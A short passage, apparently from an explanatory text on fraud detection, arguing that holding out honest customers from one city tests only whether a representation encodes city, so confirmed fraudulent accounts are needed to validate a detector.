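For other cases, they recommend methods that learn from one or a few labelled examples, though how many are enough is still an open question. The review site's honest customers aren't divided into classes that its developers could label or hold out. The developers could hold out customers from one city and check whether the detector flags them, but success would show only that the representation contains information about cities. To find out whether it contains information about fraud, they would need some confirmed fraudulent accounts.
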